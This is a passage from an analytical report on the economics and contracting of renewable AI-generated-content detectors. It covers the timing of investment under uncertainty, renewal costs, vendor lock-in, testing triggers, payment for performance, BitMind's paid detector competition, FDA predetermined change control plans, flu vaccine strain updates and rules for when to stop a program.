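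The risk to the platform has so far been much lower for text detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno's procedure for training a detector worked on all 23 model versions in their main experiment. A platform for deepfake detection is probably at greater risk, because a collection of face swaps is of little use for detecting fully generated scenes.

### When uncertainty speeds up the first step

In all the formulas above, more uncertainty about the benefit raises the threshold for starting, but some research on investment in stages finds the opposite. *Corporate Investment Decisions with Switch Flexibility, Constraints, and Path-dependency* models a firm that must finish construction before it can produce anything, and can then pay to expand, contract, pause or abandon production. Greater uncertainty can make such a firm invest earlier, because it can expand in good times only if it has already built,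 and it can limit its losses in bad times. The effect weakens or disappears when these changes are expensive, when the firm has limited resources or when its equipment wears out with use.

The same reasoning applies to a detector platform, but the effect is small in the running example. Suppose that by the time the first version fails, the yearly benefit is equally likely to have doubled to $12 million or dropped to zero. The right to renew is then worth $2.68 million on average, compared with $2.43 million if the benefit stays at $6 million. The extra $0.25 million comes from not having to pay for a renewal if the threat is gone, and it is small because renewals are cheap.

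Siddiqui found a related effect when a firm restarts paused research. The revenue threshold for restarting rises with uncertainty at first, then falls slightly, from 3.47 at a volatility of 18% to 3.39 at 30%. If the firm can also hold back a finished upgrade until the market improves, the threshold falls further, from 3.37 at 10% to 2.87 at 30%. The threshold falls because a paused laboratory can't produce an upgrade in time for a sudden boom, and restarting it carries little risk when the firm can pause it again. But the threshold for setting up the program keeps rising with uncertainty. The result therefore suggests that funders should be quick to revive a paused defense, but it isn't a reason to start a new one early.

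Another reason for early investment applies to short-lived projects. *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment* (Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort, 2008) considers a project whose returns tend to rise and fall with the stock market. More uncertainty makes investors demand a higher return from such a project, which makes postponing it more costly. The higher required return also lowers the value of future revenue, but this matters less for a project that ends soon. For a ten-year project in the paper's example, the investment threshold falls by about half as volatility rises from zero to 16%, then rises again at higher volatility. The effect requires a discount rate that increases with risk. A public agency would normally evaluate a detector at a constant rate, and in that case uncertainty always raises the threshold, however short the project.

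*Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment* (Kort, Murto and Pawlina, 2008) finds that greater market uncertainty makes a single large investment more attractive relative to two smaller ones when a firm can choose its timing freely. In the model, the firm can complete a project all at once or in two steps that cost more in total. Uncertainty makes the firm wait longer, and by the time it is ready to invest, it often wants the whole project. Uncertainty favors small steps when the large investment is available only now or never.

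The result applies better to choosing the size of a platform than to choosing how often to renew a license. A funder unsure whether to build a small or a large sample-collection system might do well to wait and build the large one. But in the model, each step lasts forever and the firm learns nothing from it, so the result can't show that a three-year license is better than monthly renewals.

Staging also works badly when nothing is usable until the end. Majd and Pindyck model a construction program that earns nothing before completion, and find that uncertainty discourages spending more when the builder can stop partway. DNA screening that predicts what a protein does resembles such a program, unlike a detector that works after the first payment. The screening may take years of research before it protects anyone, so the case for small, repeated commitments doesn't apply to it.

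Jeon and Nishihara (2026) report a proof that uncertainty about construction time always brings investment forward, so not knowing how long the first version will take to build is not a reason to wait. The effect is probably too small to matter for a detector that takes a few months to build.

### Patches that teach little and opponents who learn

The case for renewable defenses depends on having a platform that can produce a new classifier for much less than the original cost. The classifiers don't have to improve with experience, so the case can hold even if developers learn little from each patch that helps with the next, as Fontana and colleagues' results for deepfakes suggest may happen.

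Building can also be worthwhile when the funder is fairly pessimistic about whether renewals will work. The first version in the example loses $1.07 million and one renewal adds about $2.4 million, so building is worthwhile if a single renewal has more than a 45% chance of working, even if no others follow.

Opponents who learn from each version are a more serious problem, because they can make each version's service life shorter than the last. Suppose the first version lasts six months and each new one lasts 20% less time than the one before. The ninth version lasts only a month, at which point renewal stops being worthwhile. By then, almost three years after the start, the program has gained about $5 million after paying for the platform. If each version instead lasts half as long as the one before, only three are worth buying, and the program gains just $0.25 million.

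Nobody has measured how quickly service lives shrink in practice, so a funder should compare the service lives of successive versions rather than assume the first is typical. The risk of shrinking service lives is greater for a detector that anyone can query than for DNA screening, which is harder to probe.

### Rising renewal costs and lock-in

Renewal costs can also rise over time. Recent human text gets scarcer, the number of older models to cover grows, and vendors can raise their prices, as Pangram did. If the renewal cost in the example doubled to $1 million, the return would fall from $4.3 million to $3.4 million a year. If it rose tenfold to $5 million, each renewal would cost more than the harm it averted, and the funder should stop.

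Being able to stop limits the loss, but a funder who has already paid for a platform has little bargaining power. Renewal remains worthwhile at any price up to about $2.9 million, and a vendor who knows this can charge nearly that much. At that price, the funder would keep renewing but never recover the $3.5 million spent on the platform. A low price for the first version is therefore poor evidence that a defense is cheap to renew. The funder has to be able to count on the $0.5 million price, either because the vendor has agreed to it in advance or because another supplier could use the same samples and software.

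A platform can lock in its owner even if no vendor tries to exploit the owner's dependence. Staff hired to maintain a classifier have reasons to recommend another classifier, even after a better method appears. Past spending on the platform shouldn't affect the decision to renew, but in practice it often will. If everyone involved expects to renew regardless of the results, the funder has in effect made one large commitment and should judge it by the stricter standard for large commitments.

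Balter, Huisman and Kort found, however, that investors whose option to invest will expire invest earlier and invest less. A funder who expects text detection to become impossible within a few years therefore has less reason to pay for an elaborate platform.

### Cheaper tools for defenders

AI also lowers the cost of building defenses. Whether that is a reason to wait or to start renewing depends on which cost is falling and whether the defense is already worthwhile.

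If the detector needs a full $4 million rebuild after each failure, falling costs are a good reason to wait. If the cost halves every year, it would fall to the break-even price of $2.9 million in about five months, and building before then would lose money. It would take nearly nine months to fall to $2.4 million, the price at which a benefit of $6 million also covers the waiting premium.

The answer changes if renewals already cost only $0.5 million. If the price of the $3.5 million platform halved within a year, waiting would save $1.75 million but give up about $4.3 million in net protection. The funder should start now and take advantage of cheaper tools at each renewal, for example by switching to a better general-purpose model.

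Attackers benefit from the same progress, so service lives may shrink as renewals become cheaper and faster. These changes can cancel out in the formula for the net return. If AI halves the service life, the renewal cost and the renewal delay, the return stays at $4.3 million a year, although the funder must renew about every three and a half months instead of every seven. If only the service life halves, the return falls to $3.0 million.

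The delay is probably the hardest of the three to reduce. AI can generate training samples and write code within hours, but a journal may still need weeks to notice that its detector has failed, find recent human text for a fair test and approve a new threshold. If those steps don't speed up along with the attackers, the journal will spend a growing share of the year unprotected, however little each renewal costs.

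## Setting up, running and ending a renewable defense

A funder who prefers small, repeated commitments still needs a contract that specifies who updates the defense, what triggers an update, what the money pays for and when the arrangement ends.

### Buying a detector or a service

A user who buys a detector outright can choose when to change versions, keep confidential files in-house and retrain on the material it receives. But improving the detector takes an engineer and a supply of new fakes. A subscription service leaves that work to a vendor, who sees fakes from many customers and can spread the cost of each update among them. Lin and colleagues note that vendors typically maintain commercial deepfake tools and update them regularly, but found that the commercial video tools in their tests did poorly on political fakes. A subscription therefore doesn't guarantee an adequate defense.

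With a service, the provider also decides when to update. When Pangram retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026, any journal that had tested it had to test the replacement. A contract can help by requiring advance notice of changes, a month in which both versions run, and a version number on every verdict.

A developer's plan to update a defense is worth less to its users than an obligation to do so. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a free online detector and plan to retrain it regularly on the language models then in popular use, but they give no schedule. The user chooses a false alarm rate, and the detector sets its threshold using human texts of the same kind, such as news or legislation. On an outside benchmark, with the rate set to 1%, the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts but caught only 45% of GPT-4's texts.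 At the same setting, it caught 83% to 99% of AI texts from the collection it had trained on. The detector is a reasonable free second opinion, but a journal that depended on it would have no remedy if the retraining stopped.

For most users, the best compromise is probably to rent a detector and test it on their own private data. A journal, for example, can collect recent human texts and fresh AI samples, never show them to the vendor, and use them to check every update and compare rival products.

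### Testing at each release, renewing after a failure

Renewing a detector on a fixed date is easy to budget for and picks up slow changes such as drift in human writing. But a detector that breaks a week after its yearly renewal stays broken for most of the year. Renewing at every major release avoids this, but with 11 relevant releases a year and renewals at $0.5 million each, it would cost $5.5 million a year. Renewing only when the detector fails would cost about $1 million a year if it fails twice a year.

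A test costs far less than a renewal, so the two should have different triggers. The user can test the detector within a week of each major release and every three months in any case, and renew it only if it fails. Once a year, the user can decide whether to continue the program. The contract has to define a major release, for example as any new numbered version from a list of vendors. The definition should cover small models, since Nakajima and Mizuno found the worst collapse on one that Meta designed for personal devices.

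Frequent testing will sometimes give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a journal requires a detector to catch 85% of AI texts and tests it on 100 of them. A detector whose true catch rate is 90% will fail about 4% of the time, so over 11 tests it has a 36% chance of failing at least once. A detector whose true rate is 80% will still pass about one test in eight. The journal should therefore respond to a first failure by running a larger test before it pays for a renewal. With 400 texts, the 90% detector would almost never fail.

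### Paying for performance and reserving money

Paying for delivery is simple because both sides can see whether the vendor has supplied a new version. It suits research with no guaranteed outcome, such as DNA screening by protein function. But for a detector already in use, it pays the vendor the same for a useless update as for a good one.

Paying for performance on new threats is closer to what the user wants. A $500,000 renewal might pay $200,000 on delivery and $50,000 for each of the next six months in which the detector passes. If a new AI release breaks the detector after two months, the vendor loses up to $200,000, depending on how quickly it makes repairs. The vendor will charge for taking this risk. If detectors last six months on average, a vendor that never repaired them could expect only about $174,000 of the $300,000 in monthly payments. To expect the full $300,000, it would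 have to charge about $86,000 for each month the detector passes.

The payment terms need a limit on false alarms, or the vendor can pass by flagging more files. They also need a rule for files the tool rejects. Lin and colleagues found that commercial deepfake tools had different input requirements and rejection criteria, and one, BrandWell, accepted only three image formats. If rejected files don't count, a vendor can improve its score by rejecting the difficult ones. Counting a rejected fake as a miss removes that incentive.

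The funder should set aside money for renewals at the start, because a detector without an update budget is effectively a one-time build. If failures come at random and average two a year, a three-year program will need six renewals on average, or $3 million at $0.5 million each. A reserve for six would be enough only about 61% of the time, while a reserve for nine, or $4.5 million, would be enough 92% of the time. To keep the reserve from becoming a reason to keep spending, the funder should release the money one renewal at a time, after a confirmed failure and a fresh check that renewal is still worthwhile.

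### BitMind's paid competition

BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, develops its detector through a competition that pays for performance. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026), by Ken Jon Miyachi and Dylan Uys of BitMind, describes the system. The competition runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Some participants generate fake images and videos, and they earn more when their fakes fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the whole prize for its medium. BitMind then extends and fine-tunes the winner for its customers.

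The prize depends on two measures, each scaled so that higher is better. M measures how well a detector's verdicts match the truth, and B measures how accurate its stated probabilities are:

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies the measures, a detector can't make up for badly wrong probabilities with good verdicts. A detector with an M of 0.95 and a B of 0.6 scores 0.72, while one with 0.85 on both scores 0.85.

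To find out whether updating helps, BitMind tested three dated versions on the same recent fakes, including videos from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1:

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Unlike the November version, the later versions had trained on these generators, though not on the test items. The gains therefore show how much performance updates recover after new generators appear, but they provide little evidence of how the April version would handle unfamiliar ones. The versions may also differ in design, so newer training data may not account for all of the gains.

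In a second test, the April version caught 92.3% of 16,068 fake images and 80.0% of 17,039 fake videos, all made by participants more than two months after that version was finished. This is better evidence, because none of the fakes existed when BitMind trained the detector. But they came from the same competition that supplies its training data, and the test included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

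The results are much weaker on fakes collected from the internet. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for videos. These scores were slightly above those of the best commercial models Chandra and colleagues tested, but those models dated from December 2024 and were 16 months older. At a 1% false alarm rate, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. A platform that removes videos automatically would need a detector that catches fakes at a low false alarm rate, but the competition doesn't pay directly for this.

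BitMind ran this study on its own product. It published the test software and reported the weak results, but did not release the model's weights or its scores on individual files. An earlier outside test was less favorable. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested BitMind's public tool on 90 fake and 60 genuine images. The tool caught 52% of the fakes and correctly passed 92% of the genuine images. It missed all ten fakes from HeyGen, a commercial avatar service, as did the other two automated classifiers in the test. The sample was small, and the current service may do better because the test came before the April version.

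BitMind says its system keeps the training data "days, not years" behind the newest generators. New fakes enter the competition within hours, but customers benefit only when BitMind releases a new version. The April 15 version was still in service when the paper appeared in July, almost three months later. A buyer of any continuously updated defense should ask how old the version in use is, because it can be much older than the newest training data.

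### Approving updates in advance

A hospital, university or agency may need formal approval for each change to a system. If approval takes three months, a detector that fails after every six months of use will be broken about a third of the time. One solution is to approve the platform once, together with rules for later updates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers get future changes to AI-enabled medical devices authorized in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so significant changes generally require another submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can then make them without submitting again.

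In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks manufacturers for a list of planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic structure. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

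Manufacturers also have to compare each update with both the previous version and the original device, which prevents performance from slowly declining. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be up to two percentage points worse, ten updates could all pass and together lose 20 points.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the software's update had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original device. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developers had to confirm that the update was no worse than the earlier version for subgroups of patients.

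Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024. FDA finished its guidance only in December of that year, which may partly explain the low number. But RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that research covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers did not use them.

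A university could use most of this for a text detector. Its committee would approve changes to the training data, model weights and threshold in advance, as long as each version caught 85% of texts from every listed model family and flagged at most 1% of recent human texts. If the committee had approved the score only for deciding which essays to discuss with students, it would need to make a new decision before the score could be used as evidence in disciplinary cases.

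The comparison with medical devices fails in several places. A lung disease doesn't change to evade diagnosis, so a device that still meets its original targets on similar patients probably still works. A text detector can meet its original targets on last year's texts and miss nearly everything from a new model, so the targets can stay the same but the test texts have to change. Doctors can usually keep using the old version of a device if an update fails, but by the time a detector needs an urgent update, the old version has often stopped working. The plan for a detector therefore also needs a fallback, such as questioning authors. The FDA recommends publishing summaries of the planned changes and testing methods, but doing this for a detector could help people evade it.

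Advance approval also covers only changes that someone can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects to similar plans in the EU because developers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need. For a detector, retraining on output from the next language model is easy to foresee, but replacing a face-swap classifier with one for fully generated scenes may not be.

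Influenza vaccines are an older example of approving a platform and updating its contents. The World Health Organization recommends strains each February for the northern hemisphere's next flu season and each September for the southern hemisphere's, using samples from laboratories around the world. The production method stays the same, and US manufacturers can substitute the new strains under their existing licenses without another large trial to show that the vaccine prevents illness.

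Forecasts of which flu strains will circulate can be wrong. In the 2014–15 season, most of the H3N2 viruses circulating in the US had drifted away from the strain in the vaccine, and vaccination reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about 19%. Vaccine makers accept this risk because production takes months, so they have to choose strains before they know which will dominate. Detector developers can usually test an update on the new model's output within days, so they have much less reason to release one untested.

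Unlike flu, AI models have no season, and no worldwide network collects samples of new deepfakes for every developer. Old flu strains can also disappear. Laboratories have not confirmed a naturally circulating B/Yamagata virus since March 2020, and US vaccines dropped that component for the 2024–25 season. An AI model whose weights anyone can download may stay in use for years, so developers of detectors can rarely drop an old threat with the same confidence.

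### How renewal goes wrong

An update can make a detector worse at catching old threats while improving it on new ones. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models missed GPT-4's rewrites. BitMind's image detector may have a similar weakness. It had an AUC of 0.995 on AI-GenBench but only 0.674 on faces from an older face-swap dataset, and BitMind says that newer kinds of synthetic images dominate its training data. Without results from earlier versions, it is unclear whether updates caused the weakness or it was there from the start.

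The warning sign is a falling detection rate on a stored collection of old fakes. An overall average can hide this drop, so each family of fakes needs its own pass mark. For example, one of the four networks in BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.889 across a large mixed test but only 0.211 on one set of face swaps, where guessing would score 0.5.

False alarms can accumulate when a user adds detectors, as happened in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. They can also exceed the advertised rate when genuine material differs from the examples used to set the threshold. When set to a 10% false alarm rate, the detector from Zhou and colleagues wrongly flagged 12.7% of the human texts in the outside benchmark. Users can notice both problems by running recent genuine items through the whole system rather than through each detector separately. A rise in successful appeals can also reveal them, but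 later and more painfully.

Benchmarks become outdated, as detectors do. On GenImage, a 2023 collection of AI images, BitMind's detector caught 99.9% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 58% on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. GenImage is still useful for spotting a sudden loss of old abilities, but not for checking whether a detector can catch newer fakes. A simple way to check whether a test is outdated is to run last year's detector on this year's test. If the detector still scores almost perfectly, the test needs newer fakes.

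Users may keep trusting a detector's score after the evidence behind it is out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools its editors use to assess submissions. The version they tested missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, which was then about a month old. They don't show that the journal's editors relied on such a result, but nothing in the verdict would have warned an editor who did. Rettinger and colleagues found that image classifiers can report high confidence when they miss a fake, and they advise investigators to treat results as time-stamped assessments. Each verdict should show the detector's version, the date of its last test and the newest models in that test. If a user can't find this information, the score is probably out of date or soon will be.

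Laws can prevent renewal by specifying a particular version or technique. In the EU, an update to an AI medical device may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models don't change. Mehta and Hopkins warn of a related risk in rules that tie DNA screening to lists of known sequences. A supplier that complies fully but fails a test on current threats is one sign of this problem. A law can instead require a minimum catch rate and a maximum false alarm rate on a set of threats that an agency updates regularly, but this works only if the agency has the money to run the tests.

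### When to stop

The funder should write the stopping rules before the first renewal, while nobody's job depends on whether the defense continues. The basic rule is to stop when the expected benefit over one service life falls below the renewal cost. For the $6 million detector with $0.5 million renewals, that means stopping when the service life is less than a month.

The whole program should end somewhat earlier, because ending it also saves the yearly cost of the platform. If that cost is $1 million and each repair takes a month, the program loses money once versions last less than about six weeks. The estimate of how long versions last should be based on the most recent ones and allow for any downward trend.

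A detector can also lose its value because another defense starts to prevent the same losses. Suppose signed records of how each document was produced would avert $5 million of the $6 million in yearly losses on their own. The detector then adds only $1 million a year, or $0.5 million over a six-month life, which just covers the cost of renewing it. The funder should stop renewing the detector even if it works as well as ever.

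The other reason to stop is that harmful and harmless items have become too similar. In the example, suppose the $6 million benefit depends on catching 95% of fakes and shrinks in proportion to the catch rate. With a six-month service life and the same platform cost, the program breaks even at a catch rate of about 34%. If a freshly trained detector can't do better than that within the permitted false alarm rate, renewal no longer pays. The break-even rate would be higher if false alarms were expensive.

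One poor detector isn't enough evidence that the difference has disappeared, because its developers may have used too few samples or the wrong design. Before giving up, the funder should pay for two differently built detectors, each trained on several thousand examples from the new model, and test them on separate material. If both miss the target, the funder should stop paying for renewals, though it can store the samples cheaply in case a better method appears.

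Stopping this program would free about $1.9 million a year, including the cost of the platform. A publisher could spend the money on provenance records, which are signed evidence of where a file came from and how it changed. A DNA company could spend more on checking who its customers are and why they want a sequence, which doesn't depend on recognizing the sequence. Both measures have gaps, because honest people will often lack a provenance record and a dangerous customer may lie or find a less careful supplier. The new measure should be running before the old one ends, and any rule that treats the detector's score as evidence should expire on the same day as the detector's last valid test.
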